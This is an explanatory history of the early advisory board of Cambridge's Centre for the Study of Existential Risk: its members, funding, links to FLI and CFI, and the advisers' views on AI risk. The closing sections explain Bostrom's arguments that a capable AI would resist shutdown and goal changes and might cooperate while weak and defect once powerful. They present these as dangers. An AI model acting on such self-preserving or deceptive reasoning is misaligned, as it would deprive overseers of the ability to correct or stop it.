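# The early advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its members' views on AI risk

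## What was CSER's early advisory board, and who served on it when?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research institute within the University of Cambridge. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012 to study threats to human survival, including engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and artificial intelligence. For its first three years it had no researchers of its own, but it had a board of eminent advisers, who came to include the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By January 2025 CSER listed a very different board, without most of the famous names.

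The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* page briefly defines an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our entire species. Most writers on the subject also count disasters that people would survive but that would permanently and drastically reduce what humanity could become. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. The control problem is how to ensure that a very capable AI does what people intend and can be corrected.

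Two other organisations shared people with CSER. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford studied similar questions, and Bostrom directed it from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that launched in May 2014. Tallinn was one of its five founding members, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). FLI's *Our people* lists Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of CSER's first advisers, as founder and chair.

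### The founding

Price met Tallinn in 2011, in a taxi on the way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015). Price knew that Tallinn had co-founded Skype and asked him what he did these days. Tallinn replied that he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI more seriously. In Price's own account, which CSER published, Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that someone so successful in the computer industry held this view.

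They met again privately soon afterwards. Back in Cambridge, Price talked to Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had written about catastrophic risks in *Our Final Century* (2003). Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture at the university so that the three could meet, and when they did, they agreed to set up the centre.

CSER's starting date is debatable. Price dates it, "at least online", from the launch of its website in June 2012. *LessWrong*, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, carried news of it in April 2012, according to a post there, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012). The University of Cambridge publicly announced the three men's proposal for a new centre on 25 November 2012, and some newspapers and magazines then took November as the founding date.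 The proposal was also called the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk in this period.

CSER was announced well before it was a working institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, later the executive director, joined in November 2012 to build up the organisation and look for funding. Ten months later, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* described it as "a loose coalition of scholars", and Rees told the newspaper that the project was "still embryonic". In April 2015 Hebden found that CSER did not yet exist as a physical place. Ó hÉigeartaigh told her that people wrongly assumed a university would hand over funds to a centre because famous people were attached to it. By then he had raised enough from grants and individual donors for three postdoctoral researchers, whom he expected by the summer. The first of them started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, more than three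 years after the first advisers had signed up.

### Why the founders wanted eminent people

Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately chosen extremely well respected people for the board "to counter any perception of flakiness that these risks can have". They presumably worried that if a danger sounded like science fiction, academics would avoid it to protect their reputations, and it would go unexamined even if it were real. Scholars have less to fear when a Nobel laureate's colleague or a former president of the Royal Society is associated with the topic.

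Price gave that explanation in 2015, when the board was already in place, but recruiting for reputation was the plan from early on. He had made nearly the same argument in the university's announcement of November 2012, where he granted that some of the ideas seemed far-fetched but said it would be "an additional danger" if "sociological reasons" kept the risks outside serious investigation. He hoped that Cambridge would lend them "prominence and academic respectability".

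The board drew its members from different fields partly because advisers chosen for their standing did not have to be experts on AI, and AI was only part of the programme. Hebden credits Rees with quickly widening the programme to synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering, which made room for a geneticist and an economist.

### Who joined, and by what date

No complete list of members with joining dates is known. For most advisers, the records show only that they were on the board by a certain date, and some may have joined much earlier.

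The earliest known list, reported on 29 June 2012, has five advisers from outside the University of Cambridge: Bostrom, Tegmark, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, the Harvard geneticist George Church and Jonathan Wiener, a specialist in risk regulation at Duke University. Neither Hawking nor Musk was among them. In its announcement that November, the university said that "luminaries in science, policy, law, risk and computing" were signing up as advisers, but did not name them.

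On 8 January 2013, Hawking's 71st birthday, VICE reported that he had joined the board of the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. That is not necessarily when he joined, and VICE's chronology was unreliable, since it dated the project's start to November 2012, five months after the website appeared. Hawking was probably helping before the report. In its *Note on Stephen Hawking* (2018), published on the day he died, CSER thanked him for supporting its establishment "between 2011 and 2015".

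In September 2013 The Independent described a group that included Hawking, Church, the economist Partha Dasgupta and Robert May, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government. The newspaper did not distinguish founders from advisers and called only Hawking an "adviser". The evidence for May is therefore weaker than for the others, whose connection other sources confirm. Rees said in the same article that the centre had strengthened its "international advisory network".

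Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, was on the advisory board by 6 May 2014, when the philosophy faculty of the University of Cambridge (2014) posted a notice naming him, Hawking and Tegmark as members. CSER had welcomed Russell together with Peter Singer, the moral philosopher at Princeton and Melbourne. The surviving copy of that welcome is undated, but if CSER published it around the time the two men joined, Singer was also on the board by May 2014.

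In January 2015, CSER drew attention to its advisers' answers to a question about machine intelligence on the website Edge. It listed Russell, Tegmark, Bostrom, Church and two more advisers, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, along with Rees. Gopnik and Shanahan could have joined at any time before then. People with the surnames Palmer and Lowe have also been named as early advisers, but CSER did not mention them on this occasion, and no dated evidence of their membership has been found.

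Musk's joining date is the hardest to establish. The surviving copy of CSER's welcome to him is undated, but it mentions that he had already spoken about the potential risks from advanced AI, so he joined after taking up the subject in public. On 5 August 2014, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that Musk had referred to a book by "CSER board member Nick Bostrom", but it introduced Musk only as the founder of Tesla and SpaceX.

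Musk most likely joined in the summer of 2014, but the month is uncertain. His omission from the August item is some evidence that he had not yet joined, since a small institution had good reason to advertise a new and very famous adviser. CSER did mention his membership on a comparable occasion in late October, when it reported a talk he had given at MIT and added that he had joined its advisory board "several months ago". But that phrase suggests July or earlier more readily than the end of August, and whoever wrote the August item may not have thought to mention him, or the appointment may not yet have been public. He had joined by 1 September 2014 at the latest, when a University of Auckland blog post, *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots*, listed him among the advisers with Tegmark and Hawking.

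The following January, CSER (2015) called Musk a "CSER advisor" when it welcomed his gift to a research programme run by FLI. This is the last dated evidence of his membership. The table gives the same kind of evidence for each adviser except the founders.

| Adviser | Field and base at the time | On the board by | Last dated sign of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, Oxford | 29 June 2012 (reported list) | January 2015 (CSER) |
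| David Chalmers | Philosophy, outside Cambridge | 29 June 2012 (reported list) | None later |
| George Church | Genetics, Harvard | 29 June 2012 (reported list) | January 2015 (CSER) |
| Max Tegmark | Physics, MIT | 29 June 2012 (reported list) | January 2015 (CSER) |
| Jonathan Wiener | Law and risk, Duke | 29 June 2012 (reported list) | None later |
| Stephen Hawking | Physics, Cambridge | 8 January 2013 (VICE) | His death, 14 March 2018 (CSER) |
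| Partha Dasgupta | Economics, Cambridge | September 2013 (The Independent) | None later |
| Robert May | Ecology and epidemiology, Oxford | September 2013, as part of the "group" (The Independent) | None later |
| Stuart Russell | Computer science, Berkeley | 6 May 2014 (University of Cambridge) | January 2015 (CSER) |
| Peter Singer | Moral philosophy, Princeton and Melbourne | Probably May 2014, since he was announced with Russell (CSER) | None later |
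| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | 1 September 2014 (University of Auckland) | 15 January 2015 (CSER) |
| Alison Gopnik | Psychology, Berkeley | January 2015 (CSER) | January 2015 (CSER) |
| Murray Shanahan | AI and robotics, Imperial College London | January 2015 (CSER) | January 2015 (CSER) |

### Cambridge advisers and external advisers

At least two of the best-known members of CSER's early advisory board were Cambridge academics, although people often describe the whole group as external advisers. Hawking had spent his career at Cambridge. Dasgupta had taught there since 1985 and had chaired the economics faculty from 1997 to 2001, according to *Professor Sir Partha Dasgupta*, a profile by the university's Centre for Science and Policy. In 2013, Rees described the project as natural and social scientists in Cambridge working "with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere", which is also a fair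 description of the board.

The university's 2012 announcement and CSER's own history name only Price, Rees and Tallinn as co-founders, though the same profile also calls Dasgupta one. The announcement is more reliable than the profile because it was written at the time, and so is the history because it is the centre's own account. Dasgupta later organised workshops for CSER and was close enough to it that a colleague could make the mistake.

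CSER counted Rees, one of its founders, among its "advisors" in January 2015, so there was no sharp line between those who ran the project and those who advised it.

### What the advisers were supposed to do

There are no known terms of reference for the early board, and no known statement of how long members served, how often they met, or whether the board could decide anything. CSER has called it an advisory board, a "scientific advisory board" and an "international advisory panel".

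CSER came closest to describing an adviser's job when it welcomed Russell, writing that he would "provide guidance and advice to CSER's research team" on the safe development of advanced AI. CSER had no research team then and would not have one for more than a year. Either it was describing work it hoped Russell would do later, or it was using the phrase loosely for the founders and Ó hÉigeartaigh. CSER mentioned no task for Singer in the same announcement, or for Musk in its welcome to him, which was a paragraph about his companies and his interest in global risks.

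VICE wrote in 2013 that Hawking had joined "the board of an international think tank", which could suggest that he helped govern it. There is no evidence that he did. By 2019 CSER had a separate Management Board for oversight, and its *Six Month Report* (2019) is a public version of a document prepared for that board. The Management Board may not have existed in 2012, when CSER had little to manage. But universities commonly have one board to supervise a centre and another to advise it, and that division fits what Price said about the advisers' purpose.

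### How the early board came to an end

Only Hawking's membership has a clear end date. On 14 March 2018 CSER thanked him for "his continued service on our scientific advisory board", so he was still a member when he died.

For the others, there is a gap of about ten years between dated lists. CSER's home page advertised "influential and visionary advisors" in January 2021 (archived as *We are dedicated to the study and mitigation of risks*) and January 2022, but their names appear in neither copy. The next dated list, from CSER's website on 20 January 2025, does not include Musk, Bostrom, Tegmark, Russell, Dasgupta, Chalmers, Church, Wiener, Singer, Gopnik or Shanahan. Musk, Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell therefore left the board between January 2015 and January 2025. For Dasgupta the range starts in September 2013, although he continued to work with the centre after that.

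No announcement of these departures is known, and nobody seems to have given a reason in public. Bostrom's twenty-page curriculum vitae covers grants, policy advice and honours but has no entry for CSER, though it lists Rees as his first referee. There is no evidence connecting Musk's absence with his later career, or Bostrom's with the closure of FHI. Changes at CSER itself are at least as likely an explanation. In July 2023 it got a new director, the historian Matthew Connelly of Columbia University, whose appointment CSER (2023) had announced that May. In the same year it became part of a larger Cambridge body, the Institute for Technology and Humanity. Either change would have been a natural occasion to appoint a new board and let the old one lapse. But this is conjecture, and the members may equally have left one at a time.

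The board of January 2025 had fifteen members and a secretary. Rees and Tallinn were still on it, but Price was not. Connelly and his deputy, Jessica Bland, had seats, which suggests that the board did more than lend its name. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, and Mami Mizutori, who had led the United Nations' office for disaster risk reduction, brought experience of government. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon, also a member, directs the Cascade Institute in British Columbia and took his doctorate in international relations and conflict theory, according to CSER's *Thomas Homer-Dixon*. Other members included Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risk, and two scholars of the environment, Susan Owens and William Sutherland. The board had no academic AI researcher of Russell's standing and, apart from Rees, no scientist the general public would recognise.

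That list dates from an interval between directors. Connelly was leaving to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia, and *Director (Fixed term)*, CSER's advertisement for his successor, stated that he would remain on the advisory board. The post was initially for one year, while the centre made the case for a permanent one. S. M. Amadae, whom CSER's website had listed as a research affiliate in January, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She is a political scientist who works on nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. The institute's *Professor S. M. Amadae* still listed her as director in 2026. No list of the advisory board from her time as director has been found, so the fifteen names from January 2025 are the most recent known.

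## What did the advisers contribute to CSER?

Most of the advisers made no known contribution beyond lending their names, but Dasgupta chaired CSER's management board and worked with its researchers. Bostrom, Russell and Shanahan each led a branch of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a better-funded AI centre that grew out of CSER. Some of Musk's money probably reached CSER through a grant it shared with FHI.

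### Reputation

The founders had recruited eminent people to make the subject respectable, and in April 2015 Price thought the plan was working. He told Hebden that AI risk had become much more mainstream in two years, "partly thanks to CSER". He was crediting the whole centre rather than the board, and he was not a neutral judge. There are also other good explanations for the change.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of very capable AI, became a bestseller with endorsements from Musk and Bill Gates. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked FHI's growth to the book. Bostrom was on CSER's board when it came out, but he was also running FHI, so the book hardly counts as something the board did for CSER.

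Machine learning was also improving quickly. Hebden mentioned that the founders of Google's DeepMind and IBM's Watson team had recently voiced concern about unintended harms from advanced AI. Because they built such systems, they presumably had stronger reasons to worry than who sat on CSER's advisory board.

The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) cites a Washington Post article that described 2015 as the year the movement for beneficial AI went mainstream. The institute (FLI) thought its conference in Puerto Rico that January had helped to launch the process. FLI was no more neutral than Price, but it could point to thousands of signatures and a large research fund.

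CSER had plenty of attention before most of the famous advisers joined. When Cambridge announced the project in November 2012, without naming any advisers, Google News soon listed 119 sources for the story. A reader of *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* checked the 16 stories linked there and found that eight had a picture from the *Terminator* films and eleven mentioned *Terminator* in the text. The university's name was evidently enough to get CSER into the newspapers, but not enough to get the subject taken seriously.

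Fame could also work against the centre. Lalitha Sundaram, one of CSER's earliest postdoctoral researchers, recalled at an anniversary panel that Wired had written about "supermen saving the world" in her first week. She worried that people would dismiss CSER as hype or a vanity project. Tallinn said on the same panel that the field's reputation had greatly improved, partly because a centre had "Cambridge University" and "existential risk" together in its title. CSER's (2021) summary of the panel does not mention the advisory board as a reason for the improvement.

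The board probably helped CSER's own standing, since a new centre with no researchers had little else to show. But its effect is hard to separate from that of Cambridge's name or of Rees, who was already eminent. There is only weak evidence that the board changed how people saw AI risk more generally.

### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held the conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", over three days in January 2015, with 79 participants. CSER helped organise it, and Tallinn paid for all of it.

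Of CSER's advisers, Musk took part in the conference, and Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which hosted it. Other advisers may also have attended, but FLI's annual report does not name the other participants, and CSER's notice of the conference named no other adviser.

The conference led to an open letter, a paper on research priorities and a gift from Musk. The letter called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want, but it did not call for restrictions. More than 8,600 people had signed it by the end of the year. Later in 2015, Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh worked with FLI on another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

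The priorities paper outlined promising approaches to the technical, legal, economic and ethical problems that advances in AI might bring. FLI used it as the basis for a grant programme, which funded a broad range of projects. Some researchers proposed to build systems that learn what people prefer by watching them, while others proposed to make AI systems explain their decisions, to keep weapons under human control, or to study how the economy could adapt.

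Musk announced on 15 January that he was giving $10 million for this kind of research. He gave the money to FLI, which ran the programme and accepted applications from anywhere in the world. CSER's headline, "CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme", could be misread to mean that CSER was getting the money. Musk's stated reason for the donation had nothing to do with CSER either. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and he agreed with them.

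### What became of the money

FLI planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's gift in the first round, but some 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy had been following the process closely and concluded that FLI would have to turn down good proposals, so it added $1,186,000. This money also let FLI work around a condition of Musk's gift, which required it to spend equal amounts in each of three years and made shorter projects hard to fund.

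On 1 July 2015 FLI announced 37 awards worth about $7 million, of which Musk provided roughly five-sixths. The largest was $1.5 million (about £1 million) for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre that would develop policies for governments and companies on the long-term effects of AI. The next largest was $342,727 for Russell's research at Berkeley on value alignment.

FHI and CSER were to receive the £1 million together, according to CSER's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). There is no known account of how they divided it. Bostrom was the named lead on the application, and he said in Oxford's announcement that the grant would "enable Oxford to expand its research in this area". CSER later described the joint centre as a collaboration that Bostrom led with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

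The work was mostly done in Oxford. In *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, Kumar (2016) lists three papers from the first year: one by Bostrom on openness in AI development, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and one by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. Both listed workshops took place in Oxford. Cambridge is mentioned in only one of the eight continuing projects, the setting up of CFI, which had its own, much larger grant. By 2018 the joint centre's main research programme was the Governance of AI Program, which Bostrom directed with the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

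CSER's plans also suggest that most of the money stayed in Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), written a year after the award, lists work with the joint centre on AI strategy and policy among the priorities for the coming year, and CSER was still deciding whether to hire a researcher for that work. But publications are weak evidence of how money was spent, and some of the award may have paid for staff time in Cambridge that they don't record separately.

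The table sets the award beside CSER's other early funding.

| Source of money | Amount | Known part of an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn's founding gift | Not known | None (Tallinn was a founder) |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Not known | None |
| FLI, July 2015 | $1.5 million, shared with FHI | Musk gave most of the programme's funds, Tegmark was FLI's president, Bostrom led the application |
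| Templeton World Charity Foundation, October 2015 to September 2018 | $2,744,668 | None |
| Isaac Newton Trust, March 2018 | £668,145 over five years | None |

Tallinn's gift made the centre possible, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*. CSER then found two more donors: Wage, who worked in finance, and Elenowitz, who managed an investment fund in New York. Their money paid for workshops, publicity and grant writing.

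The Templeton World Charity Foundation made the first large grant for research at CSER alone, with Price as the project's director (*Managing Extreme Technological Risk*). Even if CSER received half of the FLI award, its share would have been little more than a quarter of the Templeton grant. The Isaac Newton Trust (2018) later gave money for salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote in *Fundraising Success* that this money, with matching funds from other donors, marked CSER's change from a "start-up" research group to an established one.

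Having eminent advisers did not guarantee public funding. In 2013, Dasgupta and Bostrom applied with Price and Rees to the European Research Council for a five-year project that they would lead together. The application reached the final round but failed, and another to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council also failed. Reviewers had ranked both highly, but Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Update on establishment of Cambridge’s Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, thought the European bid was always a long shot because it asked for a lot of money for something outside the traditional academic disciplines. This fits his remark to Hebden that famous people do not bring a centre money from its university.

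The advisers' names may still have helped indirectly. In his 2016 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER's "initial reputational resources" were partly why its first successful grants leaned towards philosophy and social science. He may have meant the board, or equally the founders or Cambridge itself. The Templeton project's summary also begins its case for studying new technologies with the concern of "many distinguished scientists", which is the sort of argument the board was there to support.

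### Contacts and the origin of CFI

In CSER's first years, the founders seem to have done most of the networking. Price and Rees approached academic advisers, met funders and sought out people in government, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, while Tallinn made introductions, spoke to the media and helped with the website. No comparable description of the advisers' work exists from this period.

The advisers connected CSER with FLI, though it is difficult to say which institution benefited more. Musk was the main donor to FLI's grant round, Tegmark was FLI's president, and Bostrom and Russell received grants. Russell and Hawking also advised FLI. These ties do not show favouritism, since FLI used outside reviewers, and Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality. But the overlap makes it hard to credit CSER's board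 with anything these men did together, because they had other reasons to know each other.

*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's case study for the 2021 national assessment of British university research, lists FLI among the organisations that CSER had influenced. This claim raises a similar difficulty, because the evidence for it is a testimonial from FLI's co-founder and president, presumably Tegmark, himself a CSER adviser.

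The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is the best example of advisers joining a project that CSER started. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust awarded Cambridge £10 million to create the centre, which would study the future of AI. CSER had developed the proposal with CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities research centre that hosted CSER, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Price became CFI's director. Bostrom would lead a branch at Oxford, Shanahan one at Imperial College London and Russell one at Berkeley, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's announcement, which the Future of Life Institute also published. All three had been on CSER's board by January of that year.

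The new centre was meant to build on the Puerto Rico agenda but cover more than catastrophic risk. It opened in October 2016 as a separate institution and planned to hire five postdoctoral researchers in Cambridge alone. It is not known how much the three advisers did on the proposal. But a bid for a centre at four universities needed partners at the other three, and CSER found them on its own board. This is stronger evidence of practical help than anything CSER wrote when it welcomed them as advisers.

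### Guidance from Russell and Hawking

There is no known record of Russell advising CSER's researchers, as CSER had announced he would. By the summer of 2016, CSER had a research team, and Yang Liu was working with Price on decision theory for advanced AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's update does not mention Russell in connection with that or any other project. Russell may well have talked to the researchers informally, but his documented work with Cambridge was for CFI.

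The evidence of Hawking's contribution is warmer in tone but no more specific. In its tribute to him, CSER said it was "hugely grateful" for his help in getting the centre "off the ground", but tributes are not usually careful accounts of who did what. CSER dated that help from 2011, before the centre existed, so either Hawking was involved very early or the date is imprecise. It did not say whether he had raised money, approached people or simply allowed the founders to use his name. One identifiable contribution is his statement in the announcement of CFI about the importance of getting AI right.

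### Dasgupta's work for CSER

Dasgupta is the only adviser known to have had a formal role in running the centre. He chaired its Management Board, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, and CSER still described him as chair of its "Management Committee" in December 2021. The date he took the post and the particular decisions he made in it are not known, but his appointment is much better documented than anything about Russell's advice.

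In 2016 he was also working on population ethics and policy with Simon Beard, a CSER philosopher, and they had two workshops and a paper in preparation. Population ethics deals with how to value the lives of people who might or might not exist, and so with how bad human extinction would be.

Dasgupta's most prominent work in CSER's name was about climate change. In May 2014 he helped organise a workshop at the Vatican with the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Afterwards, according to the university's case study, he spoke to Pope Francis and encouraged him to talk about climate change in his speeches. The Vatican published a report from the workshop in April 2015, with Dasgupta as one of four corresponding authors. The university credits the report with partly informing *Laudato si'*, the Pope's encyclical on the environment, dated May 2015. CSER went further in *Support us*, an appeal to donors,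 and counted the encyclical among its own achievements.

Dasgupta's part in the workshop is well documented, but its effect on the encyclical is less certain. The report came out only a month before the encyclical's date, so any influence more likely came through the workshop itself or the conversation with the Pope. The university also had good reason to present the story as strongly as it could, because the document was meant to demonstrate the impact of its research. CSER had no researchers in May 2014, and the Vatican might well have wanted Dasgupta's help even if CSER had never existed, because he was a leading environmental economist.

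### Advisers with no recorded activity

Chalmers, Church, Wiener, May, Singer and Gopnik are not known to have done any work for CSER. Any of them could have commented on a draft or recommended a job candidate without leaving a public record.

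## What did the advisers say about AI risk between 2012 and 2018, and who disagreed?

Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark, Hawking and Musk all warned between 2012 and 2018 that people could lose control of very capable AI. Among the other advisers, Gopnik thought machines were nowhere near matching a small child, and Church and Shanahan asked what people might owe to machines. Dasgupta seems to have said nothing in public about AI in this period. The critics included Peter Norvig, who had written the standard AI textbook with Russell, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

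### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom had been on CSER's board for about two years when his book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. Its central argument combines the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the intelligence explosion. He had already set out the first two in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, because a search for good plans can serve any purpose. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

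Bostrom argued that even if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent being would not necessarily understand them and act on them. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, a machine might lack whatever makes a fully rational being respond to moral facts and still be very good at achieving its goals.

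The orthogonality thesis is about what could exist rather than what engineers are likely to build. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, noted that he answered possible critics by appealing to the mere possibility of final goals that are stable and overwhelming. To show a real danger, he also had to address what people would probably build. In 2012 he argued that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human values. Today's most capable AI systems do not fit this picture well, since they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and their developers do not program one explicit goal into them. The thesis could still be true, but Bostrom's examples now look less typical.

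Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. An agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because after a change it would no longer pursue its current ones. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources are also useful for most goals. According to Bostrom, even a machine whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32, as long as checking had no downside for it. He conceded that rivals of similar power would complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understood.

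In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, thought AI would most likely take less time to go from human level to superintelligence than to reach human level from its level at the time. If so, the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed a mistake in its goals.

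The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich thought an intelligence explosion was possible but preventable. In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), he divided the process into four steps. A system would have to run experiments, discover ways to simplify hard reasoning, design new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and give these creations the autonomy and resources to repeat the cycle. Dietterich knew of no system that had done all four. He considered only the last step dangerous, and thought engineers could easily limit it. AI systems now run experiments and write code for AI research, so it matters much more whether he was right that the last step is easy to limit.

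Bostrom's example of a machine that calculates the digits of pi shows how the three ideas work together. A very intelligent machine could have this dull task as its only goal. It would have reason to gather resources, because more computers would let it calculate more digits, and to remove threats, because people might switch it off. While it is weak, it may do best by cooperating with people. But if it improves itself until it expects to calculate more digits without them, it has no reason to keep cooperating. Its makers could therefore have learned little from its earlier good behaviour about what it would do once it was powerful.

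In January 2015, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen, and that the control problem might have an easy solution. He thought there was too little information to predict a date, and he wanted more talented people, especially mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, to work on the problem early. His remark that machines were "very bad at thinking" outside narrow domains was reasonable then but is now out of date.

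### The article of spring 2014

In early May 2014, the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, though the headline named only Hawking. All but Wilczek were on CSER's board. With the film *Transcendence* in cinemas, the four scientists warned readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction.

They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain, and that machines which surpassed people might keep improving themselves. The possible benefits included an end to war, disease and poverty. They also expected dangers, including autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval somewhat later. They thought the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on whether it could be controlled at all.

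The article compared humanity to people who learn that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and do almost nothing to prepare. It named four non-profit institutes as exceptions, including CSER and FLI. The biographical notes gave the authors' university posts but did not mention that three of the authors advised CSER or that Tegmark was a founder of FLI.

The article did not explain why a superintelligent machine would act against people, which is what the ideas of orthogonality and instrumental convergence are meant to explain. But it called only for more research, and showing that the danger is possible may be enough to justify that.

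### Musk's warnings

Around the start of August 2014, perhaps before he joined CSER's board, Musk tweeted about Bostrom's book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He was a member by 24 October, when he answered an audience question at an MIT conference, as reported in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014).

Musk said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it would probably be AI. In the longer quotation that CSER published, he then compared AI developers to a man with a pentagram and holy water who is sure he can control the demon he is summoning. TIME used the comparison in its headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014). The comparison illustrates the control problem, but Musk offered no argument in this passage that AI would be hard to control.

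He was "increasingly inclined" to think there should be some regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at both the national and international level, to prevent "something very foolish". This went further than the spring article or the open letter of January 2015.

### Hawking from 2014 to 2018

Hawking gave his most famous warning in December 2014, in an interview with the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones. The interview was about a new system that helped Hawking communicate, partly by using a basic form of AI to suggest his next word. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued that it would redesign itself ever faster, and that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow.

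Hawking was describing an intelligence explosion without Bostrom's account of goals, so he explained how machines could overtake people but not why they would destroy them. He also said that the simple AI of the time had been very useful. The BBC presented his view alongside that of Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who believed people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". Carpenter still expected full artificial intelligence within a few decades, so he and Hawking disagreed more about its outcome than about whether it was coming.

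On 19 October 2016 Hawking spoke at the launch of CFI. According to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, he hoped AI would help to end disease and poverty and undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. He also feared that it would give the few new ways to oppress the many, and that it could develop a will of its own that conflicted with ours. He had not changed his mind since the interview, though the speech may seem more balanced. Several of its sentences, including those about AI's benefits, came almost word for word from the 2014 article. He repeated some of the same lines in a later speech quoted by Computerworld.

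A text on the website of the Chinese university USTC appears to be the AI chapter of Hawking's posthumous 2018 book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*. In it, he describes AI as a toolkit that could bring advances in every area of science and society, then repeats the fears he had described to the BBC. He also gives the opposing view, in words very close to Carpenter's, and replies that although he is known as an optimist about the human race, he is "not so sure".

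### The advisers' answers on Edge

In January 2015 the website Edge published *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, with answers from nearly 200 scientists, writers and others. Six CSER advisers took part, but the list of contributors does not include Dasgupta, Hawking or Musk.

Russell focused on value alignment, which means giving machines goals that match what people care about. He wrote on Edge that AI researchers had become good at building machines that pursue a goal, but treated choosing the goal as someone else's responsibility. A machine can be excellent at pursuing its goal and still make terrible decisions if the goal is wrong. He credited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, among others, with explaining why this could become catastrophic as machines grew more capable.

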